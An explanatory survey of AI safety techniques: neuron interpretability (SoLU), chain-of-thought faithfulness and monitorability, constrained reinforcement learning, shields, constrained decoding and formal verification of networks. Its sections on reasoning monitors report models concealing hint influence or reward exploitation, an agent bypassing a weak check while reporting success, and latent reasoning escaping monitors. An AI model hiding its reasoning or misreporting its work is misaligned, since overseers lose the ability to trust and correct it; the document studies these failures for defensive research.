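Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", which is a stronger claim than their results support. When they switched off the isolated residual, perplexity rose to about the level of the concepts-only model, so most of the improvement came from the part that people can't read. Isolating the residual is valuable because it shows how little the readable part does on its own, but it doesn't make that part more capable.

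### How hidden features got through SoLU

Researchers at Anthropic encountered a similar problem in 2022, when they tried to make individual neurons easier to read. In *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), they replaced a transformer's activation function, the fixed function that each MLP layer applies to its neurons, with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' values. The softmax is close to 1 for a neuron that is much more active than the others, so a feature that uses one neuron passes through almost unchanged. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). During training, this favors giving each feature its own neuron.

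The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. The researchers then restored the performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Layer normalisation is a standard step that shifts and rescales a list of numbers so that their average is 0 and their typical size is 1.

To measure readability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. At the four smaller sizes, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. At the largest size, 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, at 33 percent and 42 percent.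 The two kinds of model performed almost equally well at every size.

However, layer normalisation can undo SoLU's shrinking of features that are spread over several neurons. For example, SoLU turns a feature of (1, −1, 1, −1) over four neurons into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Normalisation then shifts and rescales these numbers back to (1, −1, 1, −1), so the next layer receives the feature at full strength. The researchers read the neurons before normalisation, where the feature looked too weak to matter.

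Elhage and colleagues found signs that this was happening. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This check was informal, and the person doing it knew which examples were which. The team warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU neurons could wrongly believe they understood all the features. They later became more pessimistic about their readability test too, because a neuron's strongest activations may have one meaning while its weaker ones have several.

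### Why equal performance can be a warning sign

The SoLU case suggests a general argument against readable models that seem to perform as well as ordinary ones. If superposition helps a network predict text, preventing it should make a network of the same size worse at prediction. Developers who accept only designs that match an ordinary network's loss will therefore tend to reject those that really prevent superposition and keep those that leave a way around the restriction. This can happen without any deception by the model, since training uses any available way to lower the loss.

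Developers can measure a residual and penalise its use. They can also switch it off and see how much performance falls, shuffle the concept labels, or remove the residual at random during training, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. These methods help when designers know where hidden information could travel, but designers can miss a route. Elhage and colleagues added layer normalisation to fix problems with the scale of the numbers, and only later realised that it might also let hidden features through. Switching off a residual also fails to detect leakage inside a labelled score, as in the hiring example.

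A more convincing test is to use the readable part to predict a failure nobody has seen, as OpenAI's researchers did with their bracket circuit. The argument for a hidden channel is also weaker against designs that openly sacrifice performance, such as transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Lower performance doesn't prove that such a model has no hidden channel, but its developers have not selected it for matching an opaque model.

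### How often written reasoning mentions what mattered

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which seems to make them readable without any special design. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the written reasoning is part of the computation that leads to the answer. But the model also has the original question as input. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore distinguishes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If most of the information takes the second route, the reasoning may look sensible without having produced the answer.

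In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' chains of thought show their real reasoning. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and an honest chain of thought should mention that. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not a sign of honesty. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged this less than 2 percent of the time.

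Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 percent), followed by those that invited them to agree with someone else's suggestion (53.9 percent).

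A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement when they answer, though the gap may also arise because the answers are shorter. In either case, a monitor needs access to the reasoning as well as the answer.

These percentages also depend on who or what judges the cases. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates they produced differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by the choice of method, but small differences between studies mean little.

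For safety, which influences a model leaves out of its stated reasoning matters as much as how often it leaves them out. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A monitor looking for harmful influences could have caught most of them, even though the reasoning was often incomplete.

Barbiero and colleagues used a test that does not depend on hints. They measured how much of the information that affects a model's prediction also affects its written explanation, on a scale from 0 (all of it) to 1 (none of it). Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, scored above 0.8. Steerling-8B scored below 0.1 for its 500 or so most active known concepts, but the test left out its unknown concepts. Qwen2.5's score is a strong reason not to treat a chain of thought as a full account of the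 computation. The text could still be useful for detecting misbehaviour, which requires only that it contain some clue.

### Monitoring reasoning while it lasts

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to monitor written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which is unusually broad agreement among competitors.

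The case for monitoring is strongest on difficult tasks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before it produces a token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read, and use them later. Multiple-choice questions with hints often don't require this, so tests that use them may understate how well monitoring works on long tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) finds that current models are typically monitorable when they need written reasoning to solve the task, but cautions that this may not last.

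However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where a monitor could miss a hint's influence even though two small models chose the hinted answer only when they wrote out their reasoning. In those cases, the models could not simply have settled on the answer in advance and then invented a justification.

OpenAI has developed the most extensive public set of measurements. Its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI has since published datasets and code for the evaluations and added results for several older models to those models' system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. Readers can therefore compare models on the same measure.

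The latest comparison is discouraging. OpenAI reports in the system card for its model Astra that the model's reasoning contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" than that of earlier models. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes this finding, argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now. The lack of a backup plan seems more serious, since a weakening safeguard can still be useful if others are ready to replace it.

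*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that training pressure on a model's chain of thought can make that text less informative. The decline may be partly reversible, because *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In one of its tests, researchers cut off a chain of thought after each sentence and let the model continue from there. A monitor then had to predict from the text before the cut whether the continuation would be unsafe.

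Models that reason without text would remove this source of evidence. An ordinary model reduces its hidden state to one token before each new step. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits of information. In latent reasoning, the model passes the hidden state itself to the next step. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. The extra capacity could let a model keep more of its intermediate work, which gives developers a practical reason to try latent reasoning.

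If a model reasoned in its hidden states instead of in text, a monitor would have no sentences to read between the question and the answer. Reviewers would have to rely on tools such as natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states but also produce false details. Ordinary models could gradually become harder to monitor in the same way if they learn to do more of their reasoning before writing anything.

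### Whether readers notice mistakes

Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning helps only if people can use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked, while others saw only its inputs and predictions. The models used either two or eight features but made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from what they saw.

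People who saw a clear model with two features were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when the advice was good. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. For example, the model overvalued an apartment with an odd combination of one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself.

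This result counts against readable models, because catching mistakes is one of the main reasons to want them. However, the participants were not property experts and had little time to study the model. The researchers who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model did so by examining its terms, not by checking predictions one at a time.

Professional training does not remove the problem either. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about two interpretability tools, one of which displays additive models like those used for pneumonia. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

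Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to check it.

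These results probably differ because the reader has to do different things. Someone can check a highlighted route through a maze by following it, but can't tell from a list of weights that an apartment is unusual. A language model with thousands of active concepts, or a chain of thought that runs to many pages, is more like the list of weights. Developers could help readers by flagging unusual inputs and showing only the few concepts or steps that would change the answer. They would then need to test whether people catch more mistakes, since being able to predict a model's output evidently isn't enough to catch its errors.

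## How constraints are enforced and what they cost

People often miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works, so it would help to make the worst mistakes impossible. Engineers have several ways to make a learned system respect a limit, some of which enforce it on every action and others only on average.

### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning gives a system two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing damage. Training looks for the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most a set limit, *d*. Most practical work on safe reinforcement learning limits expected cost in this way, according to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026).

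Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. Route A earns a reward of 10 and causes an average of 0.3 collisions per trip. Route B earns 6 and causes 0.05. The limit is an average of 0.1 collisions per trip. If the robot takes A with probability *p*, it averages 0.3*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) collisions per trip, which reaches the limit when *p* is 0.2. The best policy therefore takes A a fifth of the time and earns an average reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

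Training usually looks for this mix by putting a price on cost. It maximises

reward − λ × cost

where λ is the penalty weight. If λ is 10, A is worth 7 and B is worth 5.5, so the robot always takes A and breaks the limit. If λ is 20, A is worth 4 and B is worth 5, so it always takes B. At 16 the two routes are worth the same, 5.2, and the robot has no reason to avoid mixing them. The weight is also an exchange rate, since raising the limit by 0.01 would let the robot earn another 0.16.

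Nobody has to know in advance that the right weight is 16, because the training program raises λ when the policy exceeds its cost budget (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). But the penalty grows only after the policy has exceeded the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the penalty can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates arrive late. A system that trains in the real world will therefore break the limit during training.

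The finished policy still takes the dangerous route one trip in five. Over 1,000 trips, it causes about 60 collisions on route A and 40 on route B, and this total of 100 is exactly what the limit allows. A limit of 0.1 on each action would rule out route A, so the robot would earn 6 and cause about 50 collisions. The stricter limit would therefore reduce the reward by 12 percent and halve the collisions.

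A limit can also apply to the total damage in each run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which going left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If damage must never exceed five, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage must stay within five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn five points on average, so the hard constraint doesn't reduce the average reward in this example, but the second policy exceeds five units of damage in about a third of runs.

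### Shields

A shield is a program that uses a formal model of the environment to block unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes one kind of shield that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and another that replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe.

Shielding resembles the safety filters that control engineers use, but a shield can also enforce rules about the order of events. Suppose a hospital robot must not enter an operating theatre after visiting a ward unless it has been through a cleaning station. The robot's location alone doesn't show whether it has broken the rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules by adding a small memory to the state, which here records whether the robot is clean. Being in the theatre while dirty then becomes a forbidden state, which the shield can treat like any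 other.

Their system trains a backup policy only to stay safe. For each action the main policy proposes, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state if the backup took over right after it. If that probability is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action. The thresholds across all steps add up to the total risk the designer accepts, so a total of 1 percent over 100 steps allows 0.01 percent per step. This solves a problem with the guardrails in Bengio's simulated game, which limited the risk of each move separately and so let the total risk accumulate.

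The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designers know. If they know the exact probability of every outcome of an action, the limit holds from the start of training, provided the backup policy is safe enough in every starting state. If the system has to estimate those probabilities from experience, the guarantee is statistical. A version without a model learns the risk directly, and its guarantee applies only once that learning converges.

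Goodall and Belardinelli report these results for a simulated navigation task that is too complicated for an exact model.

| Method | Reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 22.2 | 0.0562 |
| Adjustable penalty weight | 19.1 | 0.0111 |
| Shield | 17.3 | 0.0050 |

The shield removed 91 percent of the violations and reduced reward by 22 percent from the unconstrained level, while the penalty removed 80 percent and reduced reward by 14 percent. The shield was safer, but 9 percent of the violations remained, so a shield with a learned model still falls short of a hard constraint.

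### Limits built into the policy

Designers can also build a policy that cannot produce a forbidden action. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) does this with a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions that turns one probability distribution into another.

An ordinary neural network first proposes a movement *u*, which can be any number. Suppose a wall means that the robot may move at most 0.2 metres forward, and it can move at most 1 metre back. The function

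movement = −0.4 + 0.6 × tanh(*u*)

turns every proposal into a permitted movement, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. A proposal of 0 becomes 0.4 metres back, and a proposal of 10 becomes almost exactly 0.2 metres forward. The function must be reversible because the training algorithm needs to calculate how probable each final movement was.

Rietz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a series of targets, avoid obstacles and keep its battery above 20 percent. One function pulled the agent towards the nearest charging station when the battery was low. The next kept it away from obstacles. People can plot the possible movements before and after each function to see which limit changed an action and whether a function is too permissive. The network that makes the original proposal is still opaque.

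The agent learned the task as fast as one with no constraints and hardly ever broke a limit, even early in training. An agent with a large fixed penalty for violations became so cautious that it did the task badly. An agent with an adjustable penalty weight came close to the best performance only at the end of training, after many violations. The experiment used a simple two-dimensional world and three training runs, so it does little more than demonstrate the idea.

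The method also needs someone who can work out the permitted region for every state, and so far that region has to be a simple shape such as a box or an ellipsoid. When limits are combined, a later function can break a limit that an earlier one enforced. For example, if the battery function requires a movement of at least 0.5 towards the charger and the obstacle function then applies a plain tanh, the 0.5 becomes 0.46, which breaks the battery limit. Only the last function's limit is certain to hold, so Rietz and colleagues put the most important one last.

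*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trains a flow on examples of valid actions instead of constructing it by hand. This saves the designer work, but an imperfectly trained flow can produce an invalid action, so it no longer guarantees valid actions by construction.

### HardFlow

Some generative models plan a whole sequence of movements at once. A flow-matching model starts with random noise and changes it in small steps into a finished sample, such as a path for a robot arm. WebWire's *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations*, which announced the journal publication of MIT's HardFlow method in September 2026, notes that a nearly correct path isn't good enough if it makes the robot hit a co-worker.

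Earlier methods usually forced the half-finished sample to obey the limits at many of the steps. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, argue that this is needlessly strict, because the half-finished samples are discarded noise and only the last one matters. HardFlow works as follows:

1. Take the model's ordinary next step.
2. Predict the finished sample from there.
3. Find a permitted sample that is close to the prediction and scores well on the task.
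4. Adjust the half-finished sample so that it heads for the permitted one.

Suppose the sample is a single number that must end up at 0.4 or below. Halfway through, it is an equal mixture of the original noise and the finished sample. Its current value is 0.3, which the model separates into noise of 0.1 and a predicted finished value of 0.5. HardFlow replaces the 0.5 with 0.4, so the half-finished value becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The share of noise shrinks to zero by the last step, where the corrected prediction becomes the output. The output therefore meets the limit even if earlier predictions were wrong, as long as a permitted sample exists and the solver finds it.

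The researchers tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target between obstacles, some of which were not in the model's training data. Each method had 50 trials. The step counts include only trials without a collision.

| Method | Trials without a collision | Steps to target | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided model | 6% | 58.7 | 0.06 |
| Penalty for violations | 18% | 61.7 | 0.99 |
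| Limits forced at every step | 46% | 67.2 | 0.35 |
| Limits forced in later steps | 76% | 67 | 0.24 |
| HardFlow | 100% | 52.5 | 0.19 |

HardFlow was the safest method and reached the target fastest. Its main drawback was computing time, about three times that of the unguided model in this task and about 50 times in a maze task. In an image-editing task, all of its edits stayed close enough to the original face to meet the constraint, compared with 3 percent for the method that followed the text instructions best. The constraint only slightly reduced how well HardFlow followed the instructions, with a score of 0.317 against that method's 0.322.

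Fifty successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 percent. The proof doesn't rule out those collisions, because it covers the plan and not the arm's actual motion. In another test, the researchers took finished plans from the unguided model and searched for the best-scoring versions within the limits, with nothing to keep them close to the originals. The new plans satisfied the limits, but the arm couldn't reliably follow them, and only 4 percent of trials avoided a collision. HardFlow avoids this problem by favoring plans close to what the unguided model would have produced. When the researchers removed that preference, its success rate fell from 100 to 10 percent.

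### A chosen probability, or no solution

When people have data but no model of the environment, they can use Seldonian algorithms, which let a user set a limit and the highest acceptable probability of returning a solution that breaks it. If the data can't support that assurance, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

A typical version splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate and the other to test it. Suppose a clinic wants a dosing rule that harms at most 10 percent of patients, and accepts a 5 percent chance that the algorithm returns a rule that is worse than that. A standard upper bound on the true rate of harm is

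observed rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of patients in the test. If the candidate would have harmed 7 percent of 1,000 patients, the bound is 10.9 percent and the algorithm returns no solution. With 5,000 patients and the same observed rate, the bound is 8.7 percent and the algorithm returns the rule. Much of the capability cost is therefore a need for more data. The bound also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test, and it limits the average rate of harm, not the risk to any one patient.

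Philip Thomas and colleagues tested the approach in a 2019 paper in *Science*. They used entrance exam results to predict the grades of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men, on average, and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between these average errors within a chosen limit, but were slightly less accurate.

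*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that an algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy every limit. The paper suggests that users who get no solution fall back on whatever rule they used before. But it doesn't assume the old rule meets the limit, so a clinic that gets no solution may go on harming patients at the old rate. Some applications can't use the method because they need a decision every time.

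### Restricting what a language model can write

Constrained decoding is the most common way to enforce a hard constraint on a language model. It limits the output to a set of permitted texts, such as those that follow the grammar of a programming language or a form with fixed fields. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest.

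Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that removing forbidden answers can't make a permitted correct answer less likely if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Suppose the answer must be a number, and the model gives the right number a probability of 60 percent, a wrong number 15 percent and the word "unsure" 25 percent. Removing "unsure" leaves 75 percent, so the right number rises to 0.60 / 0.75 = 80 percent and the wrong number rises to 20 percent. But the model can no longer answer "unsure". That could be a bad trade for a safety-critical system, although most benchmarks would count it as an improvement.

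In one study, ten open-weight models worked on mathematics problems and word puzzles. Enforcing the output format alone made little difference when a model already followed it. Ruling out impossible answers helped more consistently, by up to 17.4 percent. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four names, so the program allowed only answers with exactly four letters. Constraining how models reasoned was riskier. Making them begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's result on competition mathematics by 6.6 percent.

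Other researchers have found that structured output can make answers worse. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a result where strict enforcement made every output valid but reduced accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models need room to write down intermediate steps, and that a rigid format can lead them to give wrong answers in valid form. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports losses in all six open-weight models tested but little or none in recent closed models. It attributes most of the loss to the prompt requesting the format rather than to the blocked tokens.

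These findings suggest that blocking invalid tokens does little harm by itself, but asking a model to reason within a required format does more. Developers can avoid most of this harm by letting the model reason freely and restricting only its final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

A developer could use the same method to restrict an AI agent to an approved list of tools. Unlike a rule learned in training, this makes calls to any other tool impossible, but an agent allowed to send emails can still send a harmful one.

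### How much reward a limit costs

Tomilin and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of constrained reinforcement learning methods. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as reaching goals without touching hazards and walking under a low ceiling, at three difficulty levels. A method counted as safe on a task if its average cost per run was below 25. The last column of the table shows how often each method had the highest reward of any safe method, out of 24 combinations of task and level.

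| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost (fixed penalty) | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag (adjustable λ) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| FOCOPS (limits each policy update) | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O (penalty grows after violations) | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

PPOLag was the most reliable but rarely earned much reward. P3O earned the best safe reward most often, but it broke the limit in about three cases out of ten. Fixed penalties worked well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, presumably because no single penalty size suits both. When the robots had to learn from camera images, they earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit.

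The performance lost to safety constraints can be small. In one run of the goal-reaching task, an unconstrained robot drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained one went around most of them and reached 31. Some of the larger losses in such comparisons may come from poor tuning. On a block-pushing task, changing one training setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

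Comparing rewards alone can also make a method look better than it is. In *CAPSULE* (2026), one method with an adjustable penalty earned more reward than the other methods because it violated the safety limits.

A constraint can't raise the best possible reward, because it only removes options. But training rarely finds the best possible policy, and a constraint can help by leaving fewer policies to search. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a game in which an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The researchers computed the shield before training, assuming the worst about the opponent, so the agent could concentrate on reaching the goal instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

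*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) blocked language models from writing code that would break a programming language's type rules, which forbid operations such as adding a number to a list. Compilation errors fell by 75.3 percent on one benchmark and 52.1 percent on another, and more of the programs worked correctly.

The benefit depends on the checker allowing everything a good program might need. Biagiola (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested seven models with checkers that covered only part of the language and so rejected some valid code. The models had to write programs they would otherwise almost never produce, and often ran out of time. The share of programs that worked correctly fell by as much as 97 percent.

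## Whether the right constraints can be written and proved

An incomplete checker that rejects good code makes a model less useful, but a checker that accepts dangerous code is worse because people rely on it. Even a valid proof of safety gives false confidence if the specification doesn't match what people meant or the world model doesn't match the world. Sometimes nobody can find a proof at all. AI agents made proofs about software and mathematics much easier to find in 2026, but that doesn't correct a bad specification or world model.

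### Code that met its specification and missed the point

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with a tool for proving code correct. The tool turns the specification into conditions, called proof obligations, that the code has to satisfy. One piece of code derived encryption keys with parts of the derivation in the wrong order but still satisfied every obligation.

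The proofs were valid, but the obligations evidently didn't specify the order. A program with this fault might never crash or corrupt memory, but its keys would generally differ from those of a program that follows the standard, so the two couldn't read each other's messages. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. Training an agent to pass such a check would reward it for exploiting a gap just as much as for writing good code.

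A theorem can sound complete but omit a property the program needs. Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language that can also check proofs, describes a case in which an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved it correct. The theorem shown there is that decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The AI's version does compress data, but this theorem alone doesn't require it to, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

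### Narrow limits and broad ones

A rule that a car must stay at least 30 metres behind the one in front is easy to write as a constraint: *c* = 30 − gap, where *c* must not exceed zero. Two engineers with the same measurements would agree on whether the car had broken this rule, but nobody has a formula like this for "cause no harm".

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) started a long argument about the limits of proofs. One commenter compared two rules for the same program. The first forbids it from running two motors in opposite directions at once, and a programmer can prove from the code that it complies. The second forbids it from damaging anything else on the internet. Proving compliance with that rule would require describing every system the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs, since a series of ordinary requests might trigger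 one in a database server somewhere.

Broad rules can also be hard to define. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a rule against misinformation can't simply test whether each statement is true. A chatbot's developer doesn't know whether a user will post its answer online, email it to a stranger or put it in a political speech.

Narrow limits avoid these problems but miss whatever their designers didn't think of. The 30-metre rule doesn't cover pedestrians, and a DNA synthesiser blocked from making a list of known pathogens might still make an unlisted one. Designers can keep adding correct rules without ever proving that the list is complete. Narrow limits are therefore most useful against dangers that people can name in advance, and weaker against a capable system that can reach the same harmful result in many ways.

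### Proofs about a model of the world

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, while people want guarantees about physical events. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool checked for certain faults in the code but proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

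Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole human body, which has roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and compares the required knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

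A perfect proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet is even less able to confirm that it is the system described in the proof. Dickson concludes that guarantees about real systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspection.

A commenter on the essay replies that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, since proving that a synthesiser cannot make *certain* pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That is fair for a fixed list of pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also want to bound the risk that someone could use a sequence to make any pathogen or toxin, and Dickson's objection to that goal still seems strong.

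Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote one of the proposals Dickson criticises, replied that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about existing systems. For example, a robot arm bolted inside a cage needs a much simpler world model than a robot that walks among people. Omohundro's priority is to protect infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on. Another commenter answered that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

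Omohundro also argued that the known laws of physics cover everyday experience, so exact models are possible in principle. A critic replied that, without help from experiments, nobody can use those laws to work out in detail how water freezes, and that engineers overbuild things to absorb effects they can't model. Overbuilding works well for bridges because storms aren't aimed at the weakest joint, but a capable AI, or a person misusing one, might deliberately look for a system's weakest point.

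Designers can also state the uncertainty as a bound on the probability of failure. The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give allows this, and the bound can include errors in the world model, although Dickson describes proponents as expecting failure rates of zero. Someone then has to justify the assumed error rate. If errors are independent, showing with 95 percent confidence that they occur less than once in a million steps takes about three million error-free steps. Those steps also have to resemble the situations the system will meet later, which is doubtful if the system can create new situations.

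The remaining reply is to keep monitoring and have a backup system ready. This works if there is time to react, as when operators at a chemical plant close a valve after an unexpected rise in pressure. It doesn't work for the release of a virus, because nobody can recall it.

### How a verifier checks a neural network

Even after people agree on a specification and a world model, they still have to check whether a particular neural network always obeys a limit. Testing every input is usually impossible, so a verifier takes a whole set of inputs at once and calculates how high or low each neuron's value can go.

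A toy network sets a car's speed from the gap *g* to the car in front, which can be anything from 0 to 40 metres. It has two neurons:

A = max(0, *g*)

B = max(0, *g* − 20)

speed = A − B

The specification requires the speed never to exceed 25 metres per second. A ranges from 0 to 40 and B from 0 to 20. Using only these ranges, the verifier has to allow for A at its highest and B at its lowest, which gives a speed of 40 − 0 = 40. This doesn't prove that the network stays within the limit, but it doesn't show that the network breaks it, because A reaches 40 only when the gap is 40 metres, and B is then 20.

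Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the input by bounding its output between two straight lines. B is never less than *g* − 20, so the speed is never more than *g* − (*g* − 20) = 20. This proves the limit for every gap from 0 to 40 metres, including the fractions of a metre, which nobody could test one by one. B is also never more than *g*/2 in this range, so the speed is never less than *g* − *g*/2 = *g*/2, and the car never reverses.

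In larger networks, the lines are often too loose, so the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases. For B, the cases are gaps below 20 metres, where the neuron is exactly 0, and gaps above 20 metres, where it is exactly *g* − 20, so neither needs an approximation. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so the verifier relies on tight lines to settle most of them without splitting.

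The result is a hard constraint on the speed the network requests. It doesn't show that the sensor measured the gap correctly or that a car at that speed could stop in time.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on standard problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

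| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter controller | 275 | Flight stays stable within a given region | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set rules in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Power grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Any breach of the grid's limits is within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
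| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when any pixels change slightly | 123 of 200 |

The tool did worse on transformers about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, so the number of parameters is not the only difficulty. Transformers use more complicated functions, which are harder to enclose between lines. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had also left out the easiest ones. Language models are transformers, so this weakness matters more for AI safety than the success with VGG-16.

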